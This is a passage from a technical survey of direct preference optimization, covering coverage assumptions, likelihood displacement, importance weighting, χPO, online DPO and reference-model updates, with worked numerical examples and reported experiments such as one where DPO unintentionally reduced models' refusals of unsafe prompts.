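The third premise allows a policy whose implicit reward is too low by √ε for both of the first two responses. Such a policy gives each of them exp(−√ε/β) times its optimal probability. Their optimal probabilities sum to 1, so their new probabilities sum to less than 1, and the third response receives the rest. With β = 0.1 and √ε = 0.01, the third response gets 9.5%. Its reference probability is zero, so the reverse KL is infinite and the penalized objective is −∞.

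With global coverage, the same premise about accuracy is enough to guarantee that the trained policy falls short of the optimal one by at most a constant times C√ε. The proof compares the reward errors on responses from the optimal and the trained policy. The premise limits these errors only on average over the reference's responses, and C accounts for the change from those responses to the ones the two policies produce. In the example with policies A and B, C is 10. For a language model with a C of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound is too large to be useful.

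Online training with a KL penalty needs less. Suppose a separate reward model only gives scores between −R′ and R′. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective obeys the earlier bound, KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δr/β, where Δr is now its gain in average score over the reference. Two averages of scores between −R′ and R′ differ by at most 2R′, which gives

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

This limit can be loose, since it allows 100 nats when R′ = 5 and β = 0.1. But bounded rewards rule out policy B. With β = 1 and R′ = 1, a reward model that fits the stored comparison exactly can give the third response a probability of at most 24%.

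Local coverage suffices for online training because the KL bound means that the reference has to cover only nearby policies. The bound does not by itself guarantee local coverage, though. A policy can give 1% of its probability to a response that it has made e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the reference did, and this adds only about 1 nat to the KL divergence. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this analysis, therefore treats coverage as an assumption separate from the KL bound.

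### How well language models fit the assumptions

| Assumption | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|
| The reference gives some response zero probability | Never exactly |
| The reference covers every policy | Only with an astronomically large constant |
| The pairs come from the reference | Sometimes, but many datasets come from a pool of other models |
| The implicit reward is accurate on the reference's responses | Uncertain, since the loss measures it only on stored pairs |
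| The learned reward is bounded | Yes in online training if developers clip or normalize it, but nothing limits DPO's implicit reward |
| Online training reaches the optimum | Only approximately |

The most direct objection concerns the zero-probability premise. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a response absent from the data with zero reference probability stays at zero probability throughout DPO training. The analysis assumes that changing one response's score leaves the others almost unaffected. A softmax model, however, gives such a response a tiny probability instead of zero. If the third response in the counterexample had a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, it would add about 4.2 nats to the KL, a substantial but finite amount.

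Song and colleagues give a second example that doesn't rely on zeros. Suppose all responses deserve the same reward, and the implicit reward is correct except for one response, where it is 100 too high. If the reference gives that response a probability of 10⁻⁸, the mean squared error is only 100² × 10⁻⁸, or 0.0001. With β = 1, the policy still produces this response almost every time. The reverse KL is about 18 nats and the forward KL about 82.

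Both examples show that bad policies can meet the accuracy premise, but they don't show that DPO training produces such policies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) raises this objection, but also argues that DPO can go wrong even with perfect coverage. In its example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy being trained has a single adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it cannot raise the first response's probability without lowering the second's.

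If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO increases θ to fit them. With β = 5, θ ends near 0.2. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 27%, and the average reward falls from 1.00 to 0.94. This shows that coverage helps little when the model cannot represent the rewards. It does not refute the theorem of Song and colleagues, because no value of θ makes the implicit reward accurate. It is unclear how far the result applies to large networks, which are much more flexible than a policy with one parameter.

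Ma and colleagues doubt that unseen responses cause serious trouble in practice. They trained policies on a synthetic task with 20 prompts and 20 responses, and hid some prompt–response combinations from the data. DPO's average reward was 4.28 with nothing hidden, 3.98 with 20% hidden and 4.71 with 40% hidden, so hiding more combinations did not consistently lower the reward. But a task with 20 possible responses is weak evidence about language models, and average reward does not measure which responses gained probability.

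### A KL penalty on fresh samples

Song and colleagues propose to repair DPO by adding what its derivation removed. Their Hybrid Preference Optimization minimizes

L = L_DPO + λ · KL(π_θ‖π_ref),

and estimates the KL from new responses. (They abbreviate the name to HyPO, as Yuan and colleagues later did for their unrelated method of clipping the reference margin.) At each step, the training code computes the DPO loss on stored pairs and samples two new responses to each prompt from the current policy. It then scores the new responses under both models and pushes down whichever has the higher log-ratio. The new responses need no preference labels.

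In the three-response example, sampling from policy B would yield the third response 94% of the time. Each of those samples would have a log-ratio of ln 9.4, or 2.2 nats, so the penalty would act on the response that the stored pairs do not constrain. For policy A, the third response has a log-ratio of zero.

Song and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with human preferences between summaries. They trained two Pythia models with three random seeds each, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

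| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Hybrid | 46.4% | 27.07 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 68.95 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Hybrid | 50.5% | 48.98 |

The drops in KL are far larger than the variation between seeds. The smaller model's win rate is less certain because its standard deviation was about 2.5 points for each method. The penalty also did not keep the models close to the reference. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL of 27 nats is at least 0.5 nats per token. Song and colleagues used a λ of only 0.0001. They report that PPO, which uses a separate reward model, still achieves higher win rates.

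Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback raised its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with the hybrid method. The hybrid run also penalized long answers, so the KL term may not explain the whole difference.

The method needs the reference model during training, because a cache holds no log-probabilities for newly sampled responses. Generating and scoring those responses also slows training. It took 4 to 5 hours on TL;DR, compared with 1 to 2 for DPO, and 18 hours on UltraFeedback, compared with 3.

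### When both answers become less likely

DPO can lower its loss while making both responses in a pair less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The lost probability has to go to other responses. They call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

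They trace displacement to the way a network computes its scores. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. Each token z has a vector W_z of its own, and its score is the inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose each answer in the pair is a single token. A gradient step then moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. The score of every token z changes in proportion to

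⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩.

If the two answers are similar, their vectors have much in common, and the subtraction removes the common part. The remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of the preferred answer. In the made-up example below, a model learns to prefer "No" to "Never", and for simplicity only h changes.

| Token | Vector | Change in score per step | Probability at the start | After three steps |
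|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 0.2) | 0 | 80% | 66% |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.2, −0.8) | −1.04 | 15% | 0.5% |
| Yes | (1, 0.5) | +0.70 | 5% | 34% |

The first entry separates agreement from disagreement, but it is nearly equal for "No" and "Never", so they differ mostly in the second entry. "Yes" has the highest second entry and gains the most.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models by training each with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

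*Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses, found that it declined during DPO, and concluded that probability was moving to responses outside the data. That must be true, but two long responses may have had a combined probability of only 10⁻²⁰ to begin with, so the amount that moved is negligible unless similar responses also became less likely. Evidence about whole kinds of responses is more informative than the probability of two particular ones.

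### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues obtained such evidence by training two models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers then ran DPO on these pairs.

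After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The models had refused most of the requests before training, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another made refusals in general less likely.

Old data or a bad reference cannot explain this result, because each model generated its own pairs just before training, as the DPO derivation assumes. The failure is a real counterpart of policy B, since probability moved from both kinds of answer in the typical pair to a third kind.

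To find the responsible pairs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from their analysis. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden vectors that the model computes along the preferred and the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²,

and a higher value indicates more similar responses. Computing it takes one pass over the dataset. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the scores, the more the preferred answers lost in log-probability, and in the sets with the lowest scores they gained. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text itself, did not predict the losses.

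Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again above that level. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred answers also prevented the drop, although refusals rose less than with filtering. A drawback of the filter is that it discards at least 85% of the data. Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is usually harmful, and they note that DPO has made many models better at following instructions.

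### When the fall is useful generalization

Song and colleagues argue that a model sometimes should make both answers less likely, namely when a better answer is missing from the data. They illustrate this with three responses described by two features each: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reward is a weighted sum of the features. With weights of 1 and 10, the responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst and contradict its conclusion.)

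The dataset compares only the first response with the second. Judges usually prefer the second, by a reward difference of 4.5. Going from the second response to the third changes the features by exactly as much as going from the first to the second, so a policy that uses these features has to assign the third response a reward 4.5 higher than the second. With equal starting probabilities and β = 4.5, the optimal policy is as follows.

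| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (rejected) | 1 | 33% | 9% |
| Second (preferred) | 5.5 | 33% | 24% |
| Third (not in the data) | 10 | 33% | 67% |

Both stored responses became less likely, and the average reward rose from 5.5 to about 8.1. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO has no explicit gradient signal to raise a good response that is missing from the comparisons. Here the shared features provide an implicit signal. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, Song and colleagues also found that the best response, which was not in the data, became more likely as the preferred ones became less likely.

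The same mechanism produced "Yes" in the earlier example. In both cases, the model extends the difference between two answers to a third answer that lies further in the same direction. This helps if the reward also rises in that direction and does harm otherwise, but the DPO loss is the same either way.

Other measurements suggest that spillover is strongest between similar answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a single pair also raised the probability of lightly reworded versions of the preferred answer, while unrelated answers barely changed. In the refusal experiment, the similar answers were the preferred and rejected ones.

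Song and colleagues also ran a simulation without shared features, in which DPO on half of 500 responses raised the average probability of the other half. This is hard to reconcile with plain gradient descent on independent scores, where each step adds to one score what it subtracts from another. If all responses start equally likely, the unseen ones should lose a little probability. Some other detail of the setup, such as the optimizer or the starting policy, presumably affected the result.

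### Remedies from 2026

Filtering discards whatever information is in pairs with similar answers. Chen and colleagues try to use that information without applying the DPO loss to those pairs. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's weights, checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines these yes-or-no results into an update. An online version also samples from the current policy and uses the estimated reverse KL to limit the step size, so it needs a live reference, like Hybrid Preference Optimization.

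Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, propose a restraint that works with a cache. They add a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two stored answers near its reference value:

λ · ( log [ ( p_θ(y_w) + p_θ(y_l) ) / ( p_ref(y_w) + p_ref(y_l) ) ] )²,

where p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. In the three-response example, treating each response as a single token, the combined probability is 0.90 under the reference, 0.90 under policy A and 0.06 under policy B. The penalty is therefore zero for A and 7.3λ for B, and it separates the two policies without any new samples.

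Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their version of DPO also averages log-probabilities over tokens, so the penalty may not account for all of the gains. They found that a few tokens caused much of the displacement. Under ordinary DPO, the log-probabilities of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the worst-affected token in a response typically lost about 10. This may explain how a model can write better answers while the stored ones become much less likely.

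The penalty separates A from B neatly because the example has only one unseen response, so fixing the pair's combined probability also fixes the probability of that response. With many unseen responses, the policy can keep the pair's combined probability constant and still move probability freely among the others.

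## Why old samples say little about a changed policy

A preference dataset contains responses written by some earlier model. Off-policy estimation, a branch of statistics and reinforcement learning, studies how to evaluate one policy using samples from another. Its formulas quantify how much evidence old responses provide about a model that has since changed.

### Reweighting another policy's responses

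Suppose a company has a log of responses from an old policy μ, each with a reward, and wants to estimate the average reward of a new policy π without deploying it. It can give each logged response an importance weight,

w(x,y) = π(y|x) / μ(y|x),

and average w · r over the log. A response that the new policy gives three times as often as the old one then counts three times. For a single prompt, the expected value of the estimate is

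E_μ[ w · r ] = Σ μ(y|x) · ( π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) · r(x,y) = Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y),

where both sums run over the responses that μ can produce. If μ can produce everything that π can, the right-hand side is π's average reward, and the estimate is unbiased. This condition is known as full support.

The three-response example from the previous section illustrates the weights. Here μ is the reference, which gave the responses probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%.

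| New policy | Weight of first response | Weight of second | Weight of third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (75%, 15%, 10%) | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1 |
| B (5%, 1%, 94%) | 0.1 | 0.025 | 9.4 |

Averaged over samples from μ, the weights come to exactly 1 for both policies.

### When the old policy never wrote the response

If μ cannot produce some response, the sums leave it out. The estimate is then too low by the reward that π earns on such responses, however long the log is. Setting every reward to 1 gives the mean weight:

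E_μ[ w ] = 1 − (the probability that π gives to responses μ cannot produce).

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove this identity in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* and use it to measure missing support from the log alone. If the old policy in the example had never written the third response, the mean weight for B would be 0.06, because B puts 94% of its probability on that response.

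Leaving a response out amounts to giving it a reward of zero, which may be higher than its true reward. In an example by Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy earns −0.1 on average while a bad one earns −0.7. The bad policy puts 60% of its probability on actions that the log cannot contain. If all of those actions earn −1, the estimate for the bad policy omits −0.6 and comes to −0.1, the same as for the good one. A learner that relies on this estimate may pick the bad policy, even with unlimited data. In their experiments, shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 badly hurt policies trained by plain reweighting, although the shift does not change which action is best.

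They compared several remedies, including banning unsupported actions and using a regression model to predict the missing rewards. They recommend limiting how much probability the new policy may put on unsupported actions. This limit performed consistently well and, unlike the regression, did not get worse when the reward model was poor.

A language model gives every response some probability, so the mean weight is always 1 in theory. A finite log can still look as if support were missing. If μ gives the third response a probability of one in a million, a log of 1,000 responses will almost certainly not contain it. The average weight in the log for a policy like B is then about 0.06, and the estimate is as wrong as it would be if μ could never produce that response. In the rare log that does contain the response, that single entry has a weight of 940,000. The estimate is unbiased only because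 these rare, large overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

### Variance and effective sample size

The spread of the weights measures this instability. Since their mean is 1, their variance is

Var_μ(w) = E_μ[ w² ] − 1 = Σ π(y|x)² / μ(y|x) − 1 = χ²(π‖μ).

The last expression is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) explains how many samples the method needs mainly in terms of the second moment E_μ[w²], which equals 1 + χ².

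The effective sample size converts this into a number of direct samples:

n_eff = n / (1 + χ²).

In the example, χ² is 0.28 for A and 7.84 for B. A thousand old responses are therefore worth about 780 direct samples from A but only 113 from B.

The definition comes from an error bound that *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) gives for the common variant of the estimator that divides by the sum of the weights. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most 4(1 + χ²)/n. With fewer than 1 + χ² samples, the bound exceeds 4 and guarantees nothing, because any guess between −1 and 1 has a squared error of at most 4. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) also puts the sample size needed for accurate results above 1 + χ².

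These results concern the worst case over all bounded rewards. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that the effective sample size does not determine how accurately any one quantity is estimated. For example, if every response earns the same reward, the variant that divides by the sum of the weights is exact even when the weights are very uneven. Developers who compute the effective sample size from observed weights can also overestimate it, because a log without the rare response contains no large weight.

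The chi-squared divergence is also related to the reverse KL through the inequality

exp( KL(π‖μ) ) ≤ 1 + χ²(π‖μ).

Song and colleagues measured a reverse KL of 44.9 nats after training Pythia 1.4B with DPO. For that model, 1 + χ² is at least e^44.9, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, so matching one response from the trained policy would take at least that many responses from the reference.

### Growth with response length

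A response's weight is the product of one ratio for each token. If the tokens are independent, the second moment of the product is the product of the second moments. With the same chi-squared divergence c at each of T tokens,

1 + χ² = (1 + c)^T.

A value of c = 0.01 is a small change, such as when a policy shifts from choosing evenly between two tokens to preferring one of them 55% to 45%. If that happens at all 500 tokens of a response, 1 + χ² is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. The table shows how many direct samples 1,000 old responses are then worth.

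| Tokens per response | c = 0.001 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 905 | 370 |
| 500 | 607 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 135 | Far less than 1 |

The reverse KL for 500 tokens at c = 0.01 is about 2.5 nats, a small fraction of what Song and colleagues measured on summaries of at most 53 tokens.

Real tokens are not independent, and training does not change them all equally. Agapiou and colleagues dispute the common claim that importance sampling fails in high dimensions, arguing that the nominal number of dimensions is often not what makes a problem hard. Likewise for text, if only 10 of the 500 tokens change by this amount and the rest stay the same, 1 + χ² is 1.1 and almost nothing is lost. Long responses are a problem when small changes accumulate across many tokens.

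### Clipping and per-token weights

The variance is usually reduced by capping, or clipping, the weights. With a cap of 2 in the example, the weight of the third response under B falls from 9.4 to 2, and the variance of the weights falls from 7.84 to 0.34. The mean weight also falls, from 1 to 0.26, because the estimate counts the third response as if B gave it a probability of 20% instead of 94%. Clipping therefore reduces variance but introduces the same kind of bias that missing support causes. It cannot help where support is missing, because there is no large weight to clip.

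We can instead give each token its own weight, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that token, without multiplying the weights together. This avoids the exponential growth, but it leaves the beginnings of the responses distributed as they were under the old policy. Suppose the old policy refuses a request 90% of the time and the new one 10% of the time. Given the same opening words, both continue the same way, and the judge scores the continuation 1 if the model helps and 0 if it refuses. The new policy's average score is 0.9. But the continuation tokens have a weight of 1, because both policies give them the same probabilities, so weighting each continuation by its own tokens gives 0.1, the old policy's score.

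### Where the ratios enter in DPO

DPO does not estimate a policy's average reward from old samples, and its loss contains no importance weights. The factor σ(−βm) in its gradient reflects how far training has moved the pair, not how likely the current policy is to write it. The ratio of policy to reference appears in the loss only inside a logarithm, as part of the implicit reward. The loss therefore doesn't become noisy when the policy moves far from the one that wrote the samples, as an importance-weighted estimate would. Training can run smoothly while the data become nearly irrelevant to what the model now writes.

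The importance weights come in when one asks what a low loss guarantees. Let e(x,y) be the error in the implicit reward, ignoring constants that depend only on the prompt, and let ε be its root mean square over the responses that μ writes. The average error over the responses that the trained policy writes is then

E_π[ |e| ] = E_μ[ w · |e| ] ≤ √( E_μ[ w² ] · E_μ[ e² ] ) = ε · √( 1 + χ²(π‖μ) ).

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) bases its analysis of preference training on a version of this step. With ε = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for policy A and 0.30 for policy B. For the 500-token responses with 1 + χ² = 145, the limit is 1.2, which is more than enough to reverse many preferences. The real error may be much smaller if the network generalizes well, but the data alone do not guarantee that.

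The weight in this inequality has μ, the policy that generated the data, in its denominator. The reference policy matters here only if it also generated the responses, as Huang and colleagues assume. If other models generated them, neither a perfect cache nor a fresh reference makes the data more informative about the current policy.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, criticize the DPO paper for leaving out this distribution. They show that even with unlimited pairs from μ, minimizing the loss recovers the optimal policy's relative probabilities only among responses to which μ gives nonzero probability. To extend the result to all responses, they require the ratio of the optimal policy's probability to μ's to be finite for every response, which in theory holds for any language model.

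Two methods from 2024 reweight the DPO loss, but neither can supply a response that the dataset lacks. WPO (Weighted Preference Optimization) gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. It averages probabilities over tokens, which keeps the weights manageable but makes them only a rough substitute for the full ratio. TIS-DPO weights individual tokens and, despite its name (token-level importance sampling), addresses a different mismatch, which is that a preferred response may contain poor tokens and a rejected one good tokens. It estimates each token's reward from the difference between two contrasting models and weights the token accordingly.

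### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

The bound above depends on the policy that training happens to produce, which nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues write C^π for 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref), with the reference as the source of the data. The shortfall of the learned policy π̂ against some comparison policy π* is then at most about

ε · √( C^π* + C^π̂ ).

If nothing else restrains the model, a guarantee has to allow for the largest C^π of any policy the model could become. Such a guarantee relies on all-policy coverage, and Song and colleagues' theorem needs global coverage for the same reason. A single-policy guarantee involves only C^π*. Under it, the trained model will do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

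A method can get a single-policy guarantee through pessimism, which means rating a policy lower when the data contain little information about it. The KL penalty resembles pessimism but grows too slowly to provide this guarantee. The policy described earlier gives 1% of its probability to a response that it has made e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. This adds only about 1 nat of reverse KL, a penalty of 0.1 units of reward at β = 0.1. But the policy's C^π is at least 0.01 · e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴¹, so the data no longer put a useful limit on the error in its reward.

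A chi-squared penalty grows as fast as the uncertainty. If the penalty is β · C^π, the possible overestimate minus the penalty is

ε · √(C^π) − β · C^π ≤ ε² / (4β),

however large C^π becomes. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.05.

### χPO

Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method, χ²-Preference Optimization or χPO, by repeating the derivation of DPO with a different penalty. Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). They use the average over the reference of

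f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z · log z,

which is half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. At the optimum, the reward of each response equals β · f′(z) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The derivative is

f′(z) = (z − 1) + (log z + 1) = z + log z.

The constant cancels between the two responses to a prompt, as in DPO, and the loss for a pair becomes

L = −log σ( β(z_w + log z_w) − β(z_l + log z_l) ).

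Huang and colleagues also clip the difference inside σ. They include the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce the probability of a poor response to exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then fails.

The extra z changes how much a high reward can raise a response's probability. In the table, the normalized reward is the reward minus the prompt's constant, divided by β.

| Normalized reward | Ratio to the reference, DPO | Ratio to the reference, χPO |
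|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 7.9 |

The two methods give nearly the same ratio for poor responses, but for good ones DPO's ratio grows exponentially with the reward, while χPO's grows roughly in proportion to it. The constants differ between the methods, so the table compares the formulas rather than finished policies.

A worked example by Huang and colleagues compares finished policies. A prompt has four possible responses, and the dataset holds n pairs. With n = 10, the reference policy gives the responses the probabilities below. The only two candidate reward functions differ in which of the two rare responses is good and which is bad. There is about a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. In that case, both candidates fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. If it does, the optimal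 policies for β = 0.1 are as follows.

| Response | True reward | Reward the learner believes | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 5% | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 40% | Under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Both methods misjudge the rare responses, but χPO loses far less reward as a result. DPO with β = 0.5 would also avoid the large loss, with an average reward of 0.33, but such a large β limits how much the policy can improve when the learned rewards are right. Huang and colleagues show that even with the best β for each method, DPO improves far more slowly than χPO as n grows.

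### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem about χPO says that, with a suitable β, the shortfall against a comparison policy π* is at most of the order of

V_max · e^(2R_max) · √( C^π* · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The factor e^(2R_max) comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the higher-reward response is almost always preferred when the rewards are very different, so the size of the gap is hard to estimate from preferences. The best β depends on C^π*, which the developer does not know. Choosing β without it gives a weaker guarantee, with C^π* squared under the square root.

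V_max limits how far the implicit rewards of any two responses may differ, and the argument depends heavily on the assumption that such a limit exists. Policies A and B had the same DPO loss, 0.22 with β = 1. Their χPO losses differ, 0.08 for A and 0.21 for B, because the common factor that cancels in a ratio does not cancel in z + log z. But a policy with probabilities of 5%, 0.36% and 94.6% has nearly the same χPO loss as A, and it produces the unseen third response almost every time. Its implicit rewards span about 16, compared with 2.5 for A, so a V_max of 5 would exclude it. Huang and colleagues suggest controlling V_max by clipping, but the clipping in the loss applies only to the stored pairs, so training does not enforce the limit on the third response.

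χPO needs the reference's log-probabilities for the stored responses, and a cache can supply them. It makes stricter demands of the cache than DPO does. DPO needs only the reference margin, one number per pair, whereas χPO needs a separate value for each response. An error that raises both values equally cancels in DPO but not in χPO, since it multiplies both z_w and z_l by the same factor and so changes their difference.

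### Adding a likelihood term instead

Several earlier papers proposed a simpler form of pessimism, adding a term to DPO that rewards the policy for keeping the reference's responses likely. They prove single-policy guarantees only if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two candidates is also a candidate, a condition that neural networks do not satisfy.

Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail without it, using a version of the same example with a second prompt. The reference gives the two rare responses equal probabilities, and the policies for the two candidate rewards are mirror images, so the likelihood term has the same value for both and cannot distinguish them, whatever its coefficient. With a small β, the shortfall stays above a fixed amount however large n becomes. With a larger β, it shrinks no faster than 1/log n, compared with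 about 1/√n for χPO. Ignoring constants, these rates give 0.07 and 0.001 for a million pairs.

The result shows only that a likelihood term can fail. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding such a term on the preferred answers did prevent the drop in refusals.

### χPO and DPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the TL;DR forum posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives the win rates in percent, averaged over three seeds.

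| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

In the standard setting, one pass with β = 0.05, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or β is too small, and it is very large at β = 0.005. At equal β, the χPO policy also stayed closer to the reference in reverse KL, partly because χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's, so the same β restrains the policy more. On this evidence, χPO does much less harm than DPO when settings are poorly chosen, but the two methods' best scores are nearly equal. Even χPO lost 8 points between the second and fourth pass at β = 0.05.

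### A limit on every offline method

A better penalty reduces the harm from poor coverage but does not add information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for any method that learns only from n labelled pairs sampled from the starting model. The bound covers DPO, χPO and separate reward models.

Their setting is simpler than a neural network. A policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(θ·φ(x,y)), where φ(x,y) is a fixed list of d features of the response and θ a list of adjustable numbers. Coverage is also defined differently. Here C compares how much the features vary under the target policy with how much they vary under the policy that supplies the samples. It can be much smaller than the largest probability ratio. For the hardest targets, the expected total error in θ is at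 least of the order of

d · √( C / n ),

so ten times as large a C requires ten times as many pairs for the same accuracy. In the worst case, C grows exponentially with the distance between the target's θ and the starting model's. If a different model wrote the pairs, its own coverage of the target takes the place of C.

The proof uses targets that spread their probability almost evenly and a starting model that almost never gives some of the responses, so most pairs contain no information about those responses. A typical starting model may be far more favourable, so the bound does not predict how much data a real run needs.

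### Fresh samples improve coverage

Kim and colleagues show that new samples can avoid this slow rate. In their version of online DPO, each round trains on a new batch of pairs from the current policy, while the reference in the loss remains the original model.

The argument goes round by round. If the first batch is large enough, the resulting policy lies within a certain distance of the target. Every policy within that distance has better guaranteed coverage of the target than the starting model, so the next batch is more informative and shrinks the distance again. With a suitable batch size, the distance falls by a constant factor each round until it reaches the ordinary statistical error for a batch of that size, which does not depend on C.

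Suppose C is 10,000 and the target error is 0.1. Up to constants and minor logarithmic factors, the offline bound requires C/0.1², or a million pairs. The online method needs four or five batches of about 10,000, so roughly 40,000 to 50,000 pairs. The size of its first batch must still be proportional to C, because those responses also come from the starting model. The theory also assumes that the judge's labels follow the true preferences. If the judge is biased, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead.

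Two experiments gave similar results. On TL;DR, Kim and colleagues compared five rounds of online DPO on a small Pythia model with five passes over the pairs from the first round. The offline runs levelled off early and sometimes got worse after the first pass, while the online runs kept improving. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates were as follows.

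| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| Online DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| Online DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

Both methods scored about the same on knowledge and maths tests. In the TL;DR comparison, the online runs used five times as many different labelled pairs, so some of their lead may come from more data rather than better coverage. A fairer control would have drawn five times as many pairs from the starting model.

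Data collected in advance can be more useful than the lower bound suggests if the responses are chosen for the purpose. Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, computed before training so that the responses differ in every feature that matters. In their model, two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs required no longer depends on C. The computation requires features that stay fixed during training, but a neural network's features change as it learns.

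## Replacing the reference during training

Online DPO trains the model on new responses and can keep the same reference throughout. Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO) instead trains on one fixed set of pairs and replaces the reference with newer copies of the policy.

### Hard and soft updates

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference in one of two ways. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every τ steps. A soft update runs after every step and moves the reference's weights part of the way towards the policy's:

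θ_ref ← α·θ + (1 − α)·θ_ref.

Right after a hard update, the policy and the reference give every response the same probability, so every gain m is 0 and every pair's weight in the gradient returns to 0.5, as at the start of training.

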